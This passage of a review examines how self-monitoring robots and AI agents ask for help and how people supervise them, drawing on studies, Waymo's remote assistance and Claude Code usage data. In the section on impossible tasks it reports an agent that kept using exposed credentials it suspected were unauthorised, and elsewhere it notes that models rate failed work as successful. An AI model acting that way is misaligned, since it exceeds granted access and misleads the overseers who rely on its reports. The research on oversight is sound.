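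LEASH also shows why the rule uses the loss that help would prevent, rather than the loss from failure. Suppose the small agent has a 20% chance of completing one task and Opus has a 25% chance, while on a second task their chances are 50% and 95%. The small agent is more likely to fail the first task, but handing it over gains only 5 percentage points, compared with 45 for the second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score estimates the risk of failure rather than this gain, and may mislead when both agents struggle with the same task. Their results show some sign of this, since Opus working alone succeeded on only 52% of the 31 tasks where the observer intervened, compared with 75% of the other tasks that the small agent handed over.

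People no longer have to help the small agent, but they still have to deal with what both agents get wrong. The best combination failed at about 69 of the 262 tasks. LEASH never calls a person, so an operator would have to review the results to find these failures. It saves money on computation, but whether it also saves human work depends on what the operator would have used instead. It leaves far fewer failures to clean up than the small agent alone, and about as many as Opus alone.

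### Recognising an impossible task and stopping

All of these systems use a separate program to compare a score with a threshold, so the machine asks whenever the score is high enough. Many language-model agents have no such program, and have to decide for themselves whether to stop. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested whether agents act on what they have noticed. (They work at Salesforce and are not the team that modelled a robot arm.)

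One study took tasks that an agent could complete and changed them so that it no longer could. In one task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. Others had contradictory requirements, or a trap that the agent could discover only after it had started. The right response was to stop and correctly report why the task could not be completed.

An agent built on GPT-5.5 recognised the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but gave the right response in only 26. The scoring also failed an agent that stopped but gave the wrong reason in its report, so the agent did not necessarily carry on in the other 28. Still, the gap is large, and it shows that a good forecast is not enough if nothing makes the agent act on it. Chen and colleagues cite a real case from OpenAI's investigation of an attack by its agents on the Hugging Face platform in 2026. One agent acknowledged that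 using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

The researchers then had a program search for better versions of the agent's harness (the prompts and control software around the model), with separate searches for command-line and customer-service tasks. When the search rewarded only correct stopping, the share of right responses on the tasks used for the search rose from 45% to 94% for command-line tasks and from 42% to 61% for customer service. But the resulting customer-service version solved only nine of 32 new solvable tasks, compared with 19 for the original. A customer-service version selected for both stopping and completing tasks also solved 19. It responded correctly to only 10 of 32 new impossible tasks, compared with eight for the original, and failed to stop properly at any of the 11 traps.

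Better judgement did not reliably lead to better behaviour either. When the researchers separately asked these two customer-service versions how likely it was that each task was possible, both versions answered about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83. Yet one solved only half as many of the possible tasks as the other.

An operator could let the surrounding software stop the agent instead of relying on the agent to decide. In another test, a program read the state of the computer and filed the report that abandoned the task. Its reports were correctly formed for 53 of the 64 impossible tasks. Chen and colleagues gave the agent no credit for these because they wanted to measure what the agent itself did. An operator would care less about whether the agent or the program filed the report, but would need to know how often such a program abandons possible tasks.

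### What would have happened without help

To set a threshold well, an operator has to know how many requests are false alarms. Ordinary use does not show this, because when a robot asks which bowl to use and a person points to the plastic one, nobody finds out which bowl the robot would have picked.

In the 10,000-task example, the operator sees 1,080 requests and 8,920 tasks that the machine did alone, 10 of which failed. The operator can count those failures once somebody discovers them, but cannot see that 990 of the requests were unnecessary. The record would look the same if 900 of the requests had been warranted.

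Asking for help can spoil the training of a machine's failure predictor. If engineers label every task that succeeded with help as a success, the predictor learns that the situations where the machine asked were safe, and the machine stops asking there. If they leave these tasks out, the predictor learns only from situations where the machine was already confident.

Researchers avoid the problem by testing machines on cases with known answers. Yuan and colleagues labelled each test case as clear, ambiguous or beyond the robot's ability, so they could count unnecessary questions. Chen and colleagues kept the original, possible version of each task, which shows when an agent gives up needlessly. Wang and colleagues switched off handovers while recording their 99 reference tasks. These methods measure false alarms in the test cases, but the rate may differ in real use.

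During real use, an operator could refuse a small, random share of requests and let the machine continue alone. If the operator refused 5% of 1,080 requests, the machine would do 54 tasks without help and fail four or five of them on average. The number could easily be one or nine by chance, so this would give only a rough estimate of how often the machine needs help when it asks. Refusing help is also acceptable only where a failure does little harm, and those are the tasks where false alarms matter least to safety.

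A safer method is to record, before anyone answers, what the machine would have done. If the robot's first choice was the plastic bowl and the person also chooses it, the question was probably unnecessary. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, proposes a format that could hold such a record for office work. It stores each change a person makes to an agent's draft, and distinguishes an agent that deliberately declined to decide from one that ran out of time. If reviewers approve nearly all of an agent's drafts unchanged, the agent may be asking too often, or the reviewers may not be reading them carefully. The method also works only for choices the machine can state in advance, so a robot arm can record which cup it meant to pick up, but not whether it would have dropped it.

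## How people respond when a machine says it needs them

A request for help is useful only if the person who receives it can understand the problem and solve it. Engineers often assume that the person can. The experiments with KnowNo, for example, assumed that people always answered correctly. Psychologists who study control rooms and cockpits have doubted this assumption for decades, and some of their work suggests that a machine could make its supervisor's job harder by rarely needing help.

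### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers of these plants automate what they can and leave the operator with the cases that are too unusual to automate. Automation also takes away the practice that would have helped the operator handle those cases.

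Operators who watch an automatic system lose their skill first, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching, an expert may control the process like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

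Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the supervisors of her time still relied on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would not have.

Operators who answer an alarm also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone answering an alarm has no time for that and has to make urgent decisions with very little information.

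Bainbridge thought operators could not solve this by watching more carefully, because experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which supports the case for self-monitoring. But somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and people do not watch a system closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

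Her paper draws on other researchers' studies and has no experiment of its own. It gives good reasons to expect trouble when people take over, but does not estimate how much.

### Rarer failures and less practice

The same argument applies to a self-monitoring machine. Suppose one person supervises robots that attempt 1,000 tasks a day, fail at 1% of them and predict 90% of the failures. The supervisor gets nine warranted requests for help a day, which is useful practice, and one failure a day happens without warning, which is a good reason to keep watching. If engineers reduce the failure rate to 0.1% and the robots predict 99% of failures, the supervisor gets about one warranted request a day, and a failure happens without warning only once in 100 days, by which time the supervisor has probably stopped watching.

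The improved system is still likely to do less harm overall. Silent failures are 100 times rarer, so each one would have to do 100 times as much damage to cancel out the gain. That seems unlikely in a warehouse, where a late discovery might mean a few more broken boxes, but more plausible in a chemical plant, where a fault that nobody notices for an hour can become a disaster.

Self-repair can add to the problem. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. A robot that corrects its self-model every time its arm bends a little further could hide the damage in the same way. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and check for unusual changes. The robot should therefore probably report each correction, even when it has recovered fully, though somebody would then have to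 read the reports.

### Students and trained operators

Researchers have tested part of this argument by comparing people who work with different amounts of automation. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of these experiments using a rank correlation. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 means that it always went with worse ones. When the automation worked, performance tended to be better with more of it (average correlation 0.51, 16 experiments). When it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, performance tended to be worse if there had been more automation (−0.34, nine experiments). More automation also tended to reduce people's workload and their awareness of the situation, but these effects were weaker and varied between experiments.

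The decline after a breakdown was steepest when the automation chose what to do as well as analysing information. The correlation in that case was −0.90, although this figure seems to rest on only two experiments. Most robots and agents that monitor themselves also choose their own actions, so they belong to the group with the steepest decline.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that these results come mostly from students doing simple laboratory tasks they had learned in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments used anybody else, and one of those used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and the amount of automation made no difference.

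In one experiment, licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator. More automation did not change their routine performance or workload, and it improved their awareness of the situation, whereas Bainbridge's argument would predict that awareness would decline. Trained operators may use the time that automation saves to follow the process more closely.

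The objection weakens the case that automation leaves professionals unprepared, but does not show that they cope well. Jamieson and Skraaning report no result for their own operators after a breakdown, so the only evidence on trained people who have to take over is one experiment that found no effect. For people with little training, such as office workers who supervise software agents, the student results may be the better guide.

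### False alarms send people back to watching

Supervisors also have to decide how much to trust an alert, and how much to trust its absence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) studied both with 32 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Each trial lasted 30 seconds.

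One group had no help. The others had an aid that gave spoken alerts, and the researchers told them whether it was reliable and, if not, which kind of error it made. A false alarm was an alert when the gauge was within its range, and a miss was a failure without an alert. The table also shows d′, a measure of how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, where 0 means guessing and higher is better.

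| Aid | Failures with an alert | False alarms | Response time after a correct alert | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (without an alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The aid that raised false alarms never missed a failure, yet students who had it did worse than those with no aid. They took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as students with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms.

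These students also did worse at the joystick task when no alert had sounded. They could safely have ignored the gauge then, because their aid never missed a failure, but they apparently kept looking at it. Their average joystick error was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid missed failures and 98 and 131 for the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Eye-tracking evidence is consistent with this behavior. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, studied pilots flying simulated drones with similar aids. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention back to the instruments.

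This matters for self-monitoring, which is supposed to let people look away. If false alarms have this effect on supervisors, they add work twice, once when people answer them and again when people go back to watching. An engineer who counts only the minutes spent on each request will therefore set the threshold too low.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms harm trust more than misses do because people notice false alarms at once but may discover a miss late or not at all. This may not be the whole explanation, since *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) cites evidence that people can make less use of an aid prone to false alarms even when both kinds of error look alike.

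The students coped surprisingly well with misses. Those whose aid missed most failures trusted its alerts completely, and spotted about 95% of the missed failures themselves. But they knew the aid often missed failures and saw a new failure every minute or two, while a supervisor who sees one every few months has much less reason to look.

When people watch a reliable system too little, psychologists call this loss of vigilance "complacency". It can also affect decisions people make with a computer's advice. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes from such advice. The experiment with the gauge could not measure complacency well because failures were so frequent.

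### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Professionals do not always react to false alarms as the students did. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 real alerts at five air traffic control facilities.

 

The alerts warn that two aircraft are about to come too close together. Overall, 47% were false, close to the 44% for students whose aid was prone to false alarms. Yet at facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them.

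The controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were clearly following the traffic themselves and the alert was a backup. The supervisor of a self-monitoring machine may have only the alert to indicate that something is wrong. The result therefore shows that trained people can tolerate many false alarms while they keep watching, but it doesn't show that they could tolerate them after they stop watching.

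Other systems have even higher rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisance alerts, based on how long the alerts lasted and on how often and when controllers responded. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system produced over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. The finding from facilities with a 47% rate may not apply to controllers who get so few real alerts.

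### Drivers who have looked away

Cars leave much less time to respond. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, compared cars that control only their speed and distance with cars that largely drive themselves. Drivers still have to watch the road in the first kind but can do something else in the second. With either system, drivers who did other tasks were less aware of the situation than they were when driving manually.

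Findings on partly automated cars are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving, while others did not. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

The driving monitor that Liang and colleagues tested gave about 1.4 seconds of warning for the failures it caught. The students who received many false alarms took longer than that just to press a key, even with the gauge already in front of them. A driver has to look up, understand the traffic and choose what to do, which will usually take even longer.

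Bainbridge advised relying on an automatic response, however expensive, for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers cannot make one reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. When there is slightly more time, people can take a few well-practised actions to keep the system stable while they think. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should stop.

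### Telling people how sure the machine is

A machine could show its confidence with each alert, so that people know which to check first. This should reduce the harm from false alarms, because a supervisor can treat a 20% warning differently from a 90% one. However, two laboratory studies suggest that people do not get this benefit automatically.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested how well people could decide whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a d′ of 3, so it would be right about 93% of the time if misses and false alarms were equally frequent. The paper compared people's performance with several models of how two sources of information can combine. People working with the aid performed almost as badly as the least efficient models predicted, and used its information much less efficiently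 than pairs of people used each other's. They seem to have given the aid too little weight, even though it reported its certainty.

Colcombe's doctoral dissertation on detecting conflicts tested graded alerts, which used two or three levels to give people more information about how likely a conflict was. Lowering the alert threshold caused more false alarms and made people worse at their other tasks, and grading the alerts did not lessen this decline. Alerts that used speech or other sounds also tended to pull attention from the other tasks immediately.

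People who distrust a machine may do its work as well as their own. Bainbridge described an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Showing people the machine's confidence could still help if they had time to learn how accurate it was, or if the machine used it to decide which requests to send first. With language-model agents that report 90% confidence but succeed half the time, people would mostly learn to ignore the number.

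### Explaining what went wrong

Explanations have produced more encouraging results. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) asked whether people without technical training could help a robot that had stopped partway through a task. The robot, a simulated one-armed Fetch, had to carry an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, for instance because the object was out of reach or hidden behind another.

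The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 70. Everyone first saw six failures without any explanation, and had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. They then saw 12 more failures, and most groups received one of four kinds of explanation:

- the action that failed, for example that the robot could not find the object;
- the failed action and its cause, for example that the object was hidden from view;
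- the failed action and the last action that had succeeded;
- all of these together.

A fifth group received no explanation. People identified the failure better when the explanation included its cause than when it named only actions or when they received no explanation. Explanations that included the cause also helped people find a solution more than no explanation did. Mentioning the last successful action helped too, and the fullest explanation worked best overall. It was particularly useful for faults inside the robot, which people could not see in the pictures.

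These explanations provide some of the information Bainbridge said a person lacks when taking over, namely what the machine was just doing and what state things are in now. With only an alert, such as a message that the robot could not find the object, the person has to work this out.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's sensor readings and the status of its actions. It learned from simulations in the kitchen, and on average about 82% of its explanations were correct in a simulated office. In a second experiment, with 41 people, these explanations helped participants identify causes about as much as explanations written by the researchers did. Participants also did better at finding solutions than with no explanation, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had chosen the best of ten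 versions of the network by its results in the same office simulations, so it might do somewhat worse elsewhere.

The experiment applies better to a household robot that can stop and wait than to a car. Each failure had a single cause and a single solution, which the researchers chose so that an ordinary person could understand them. They measured whether people were right, but did not report whether the explanations saved people time. A wrong explanation might be worse than none if it leads someone to look for a hidden object when the problem is the robot's arm.

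### Finding the decision that needs checking

A software agent may leave a record of hundreds of steps, and the person who takes over has to find the ones that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested outside monitors that pick out decisions for users to check and point to the evidence. For example, an agent that analyses data might drop incomplete records. This may be reasonable, but the user should know because it changes which people the results describe.

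One test used 100 real sessions with coding agents in which the user later objected to something. The monitor received only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision the user needed to check. The best of eight models scored 0.52 out of 1. Most of the models scored higher when a program arranged the record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, improved from 0.38 to 0.48.

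These scores measure the monitors, not the people who would read their findings, but they suggest that users cannot yet rely on a monitor to choose what they review. If a monitor flags the wrong decision, it may also lead users to think the rest of the record is fine.

### Keeping supervisors in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some may do so without being told. She knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. Someone supervising robots could steer one of them for 20 minutes a day. Where this is too dangerous or expensive, operators need a simulator. A simple one can teach them how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately.

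Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover such faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Bainbridge rejected the idea of keeping people alert by making the machine fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting the system. Frequent real alarms do keep operators in practice as part of their normal work, but better self-monitoring is meant to reduce them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely have to rescue, may need the greatest investment in training.

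## Whether the total work of supervision falls in practice

Suppose a robot runs for 30 minutes on average before it needs help, and each request takes a person 2 minutes. The person can help other robots while the first one runs, so the number of robots that one person can supervise is

time a robot runs unattended ÷ time each request takes + 1 = 30 ÷ 2 + 1 = 16

Each robot runs for 30 minutes between requests and then needs 2 minutes of the person's time, so one person can supervise at most 16 robots. If the robots ran for 60 minutes between requests, or if each request took 1 minute, one person could supervise 31.

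The formula counts only the work of answering requests. If the person also spends a minute per cycle reviewing what each robot did, each robot takes 3 of every 32 minutes, and one person can supervise only ten. Repairs and tests of the monitor reduce the number further.

### When requests arrive together

The figure of 16 also assumes that each request arrives just as the person finishes the previous one. In practice requests overlap, and robots have to wait. If requests arrive at random times and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 5.4 minutes with 16 robots, even though the person is idle about 14% of the time. With eight robots, the average wait is about 1.3 minutes. An employer whose robots can't wait five minutes may therefore need twice as many people as the formula gives.

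People who share one queue of requests can answer faster, because whoever is free takes the next one. But this works well only if the robots need help for unrelated reasons. If a wireless network fails and stops all of one person's 16 robots at once, someone working alone would reach the last one after 30 minutes. Sharing the queue doesn't help if the same failure has stopped everyone else's robots too.

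### Why a machine might ask less often

A machine may ask for help less often because it has become more competent and fails less. It may also have become better at predicting its failures, so it raises fewer false alarms. Or engineers may have raised the threshold at which it asks, so more of its failures happen without a request for help.

All three changes can have the same effect on the number of requests, but only better prediction improves self-monitoring. A higher threshold may not save any work, because people have to deal with the extra silent failures later. Telling the three changes apart requires knowing how many requests were unnecessary and how many failures happened without a request.

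### Seventy agents for 3,000 robotaxis

The argument can be tested on public roads with robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver and can request help from remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often their vehicles request this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) reports that all seven refused to say. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told him only that the frequency varies.

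Waymo, which operates robotaxis in six American cities, told the senator in its letter that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer questions that the cars send to a shared pool, usually within seconds, but do not watch the cars. The car's own software still does the driving and can reject the advice.

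The fleet provides more than 400,000 paid trips and drives more than 4 million miles a week. Having 70 agents on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. Assuming the cars average 15 miles an hour, human drivers would need about 267,000 hours to cover the same distance, so the work of driving and watching the road falls very sharply.

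The staffing figures are less informative about how often the cars need help, because 1.8 minutes per trip is enough time for three requests of 30 seconds each. Human Progress argued in *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* that the ratio shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. This may well be true, but the ratio doesn't show that requests are rare. Ratios can also reflect regulation more than need. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

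Waymo says its cars now make fewer requests for advice per mile, but it has not published the rate. It also says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. These requests are false alarms in the sense that the car didn't need help. They needn't waste much time, because a car can keep driving while it waits, and the agent may not have started working on the question. The same rate of false alarms would waste much more time for a robot arm that stops and waits for every answer.

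Waymo can't always tell which help was necessary. In a filing to California's regulator about stopped cars, Waymo said that an expert would have to review each stop, and that even a car that received help may not have needed it. This makes it hard to say whether the request rate is falling because the cars drive better or because they monitor themselves better.

Motional, another robotaxi company, provided clearer evidence of better driving. In its reply to Markey, it said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by almost 90%. But Motional did not give the totals, so the share may have fallen because other requests became more common.

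### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion in some cases.

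The early stages of the outage went fairly smoothly. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that problems began as the outage lasted into the evening and the cars approached fully dark junctions cautiously. More cars then sent requests for remote checks, which increasingly overloaded the system.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each car normally asks for help every 30 minutes and each request takes an agent 1 minute. By the formula, one agent can then serve 31 cars. During a power cut, each car reaches a dark junction every 3 minutes and asks for confirmation at half of them, or once every 6 minutes. One agent can now serve only seven cars. The company would need more than four times as many agents at once, and a car that receives an answer may ask again at the next junction.

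Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford University that studies law and technology, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately, with an agent answering one question and then taking the next from anywhere in the fleet.

People outside Waymo did some of the work. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

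Waymo described the disruption to emergency services more cautiously, telling the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand during the peak of the outage. This count and the city's may both be right, because a car can block an ambulance without anyone moving it by hand. City officials and the company agreed, according to SFCTA, that they rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

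Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A request that is sensible for one car can be harmful when hundreds of cars make it at once. In a backlog, each new request also delays all the requests behind it. Asking then does more harm, so under the asking rule the machine should ask less readily, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for this.

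Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. The update should remove false alarms if the cars already crossed these junctions safely, but it could cause silent failures if some of the checks prevented mistakes. Waymo has not published figures that would distinguish between these possibilities.

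A company can also reduce the number of machines in service. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, add staff or transfer work to another centre. This should prevent ordinary overload, but in a power cut the cars already on the road also have to reach a safe place to park. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

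### The rest of the robotaxi workforce

Waymo says in its letter that the 70 remote agents are few compared with the other staff who support its fleet. Those staff include mechanics, electricians, cleaners and other service staff, security guards, facilities managers, and professional drivers who validate the technology. The company gives no exact numbers for them, but mentions hundreds of jobs in the cities it serves.

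Some of this work is not supervision. An ordinary taxi also needs a mechanic, and a human taxi driver often cleans and refuels the car. The validation drivers' work does count as supervision because they help check whether the system works. So does the work of the agents who respond to collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing, although Waymo already includes them in the 70.

Remote assistance also creates work, because somebody has to check the agents who provide it. Waymo reviews samples of its agents' decisions, coaches the agents every month and recertifies them every six months. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, records its agents' screens and turns mistakes into training simulations. Its agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

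These checks matter because a correct request can receive a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car's software was supposed to reject unsafe advice but did not.

Tesla's remote staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. This may save a trip by a field worker or first responder, but steering takes more attention than answering a question.

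Robotaxis have greatly reduced the work of driving and watching the road, but they have added the work of answering the cars' requests, recovering stalled cars and checking the remote staff. The saving comes mainly from the cars' ability to drive, since a car that could not handle ordinary traffic would need constant help even if it always asked for it at the right moments. Self-monitoring adds to the saving by letting the company remove the person who would otherwise watch for the remaining problems.

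### Fewer interventions per coding session

A software agent that fails does not strand passengers, and its users can often test its work before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It reports that among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

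Greater competence is therefore a likely explanation. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, even if it is no better at predicting its mistakes. Employees may also have learned to give clearer instructions or decided to intervene less. Anthropic measured the success rate by having Claude classify the difficulty and outcome of each session. Earlier tests found that language models often rate failed work as successful, so the doubling is less certain than it would be if people had checked the results.

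The figure is also per session, so if employees started 64% more sessions, they would intervene as often in total as before. An intervention could be a one-word approval or half an hour of debugging, and the study did not report how long people spent intervening or reviewing the finished code.

Claude Code is also working for longer without stopping, at least in extreme cases. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, although this figure has since fallen somewhat. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

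The number of agents one person can supervise varies widely across these turn lengths. If a user needs 45 seconds to read the result of a typical turn and reply, the formula gives two agents. If a 45-minute turn takes five minutes to review, it gives ten. To supervise ten agents, a user therefore needs tasks that produce long turns, which are rare, and results that are quick to check.

Long turns increased smoothly across new model releases. Anthropic took this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, since they would probably have produced sudden jumps. Users may have grown more trusting or given the agent more ambitious work, and the product also improved.

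Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Much of this time is presumably ordinary work, such as deciding what to build, so the figure doesn't measure supervision. But it shows that people don't just start the agent and leave it alone all week, even though its turns have become longer.

### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

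Anthropic attributes this to people changing how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check every action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This can save a lot of effort. If each turn contains ten actions, a user who approves each one makes 1,000 decisions in 100 turns, while a user who approves automatically and interrupts nine turns makes nine.

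A user who automatically approves an agent's actions still has to notice when to interrupt, so some of the work has moved from approving to watching. Anthropic did not measure how closely people watch, and automatic approval can also be a sign of complacency. Experienced users interrupt more often, so it is unlikely that they have, as a group, simply stopped paying attention. But Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

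The user, not the agent, decides whether to approve actions automatically. Turning on this setting removes thousands of approval requests at once, even if the agent is no better at monitoring itself. This saves work if nearly all the actions are safe, but it also removes the warning before the few that are unsafe.

People seem to be less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

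### When the agent asks first

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty.

That is plausible, but an agent that asked more questions on every hard task would show the same pattern. Such an agent might not ask in the attempts that were about to fail, or when an answer could prevent the failure. Anthropic similarly warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops.

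The reasons for stopping also show that many questions have little to do with predicting failure.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
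| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent that needs a password has to ask for it, however well it predicts its own failures. When an agent asks the user to choose between approaches, it may be uncertain, or the user may want to make that decision anyway. Among the reasons users interrupt an agent, corrections and missing context are the most relevant to self-monitoring, because some of them mark moments when the agent should have asked but carried on. Claude sorted these reasons into groups, and the study does not show how many of the interruptions prevented a failure.

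Users who switch to automatic approval do less work approving actions, and some of that work has shifted to watching the agent and interrupting it. The agent's questions replace some of the watching, but Anthropic's figures can't show how much. This kind of supervision is also easier in programming than in law or medicine, where checking an answer may require as much expertise as producing it.

### Where the review work goes

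Counting interventions during a session leaves out the work that comes afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product.

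The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

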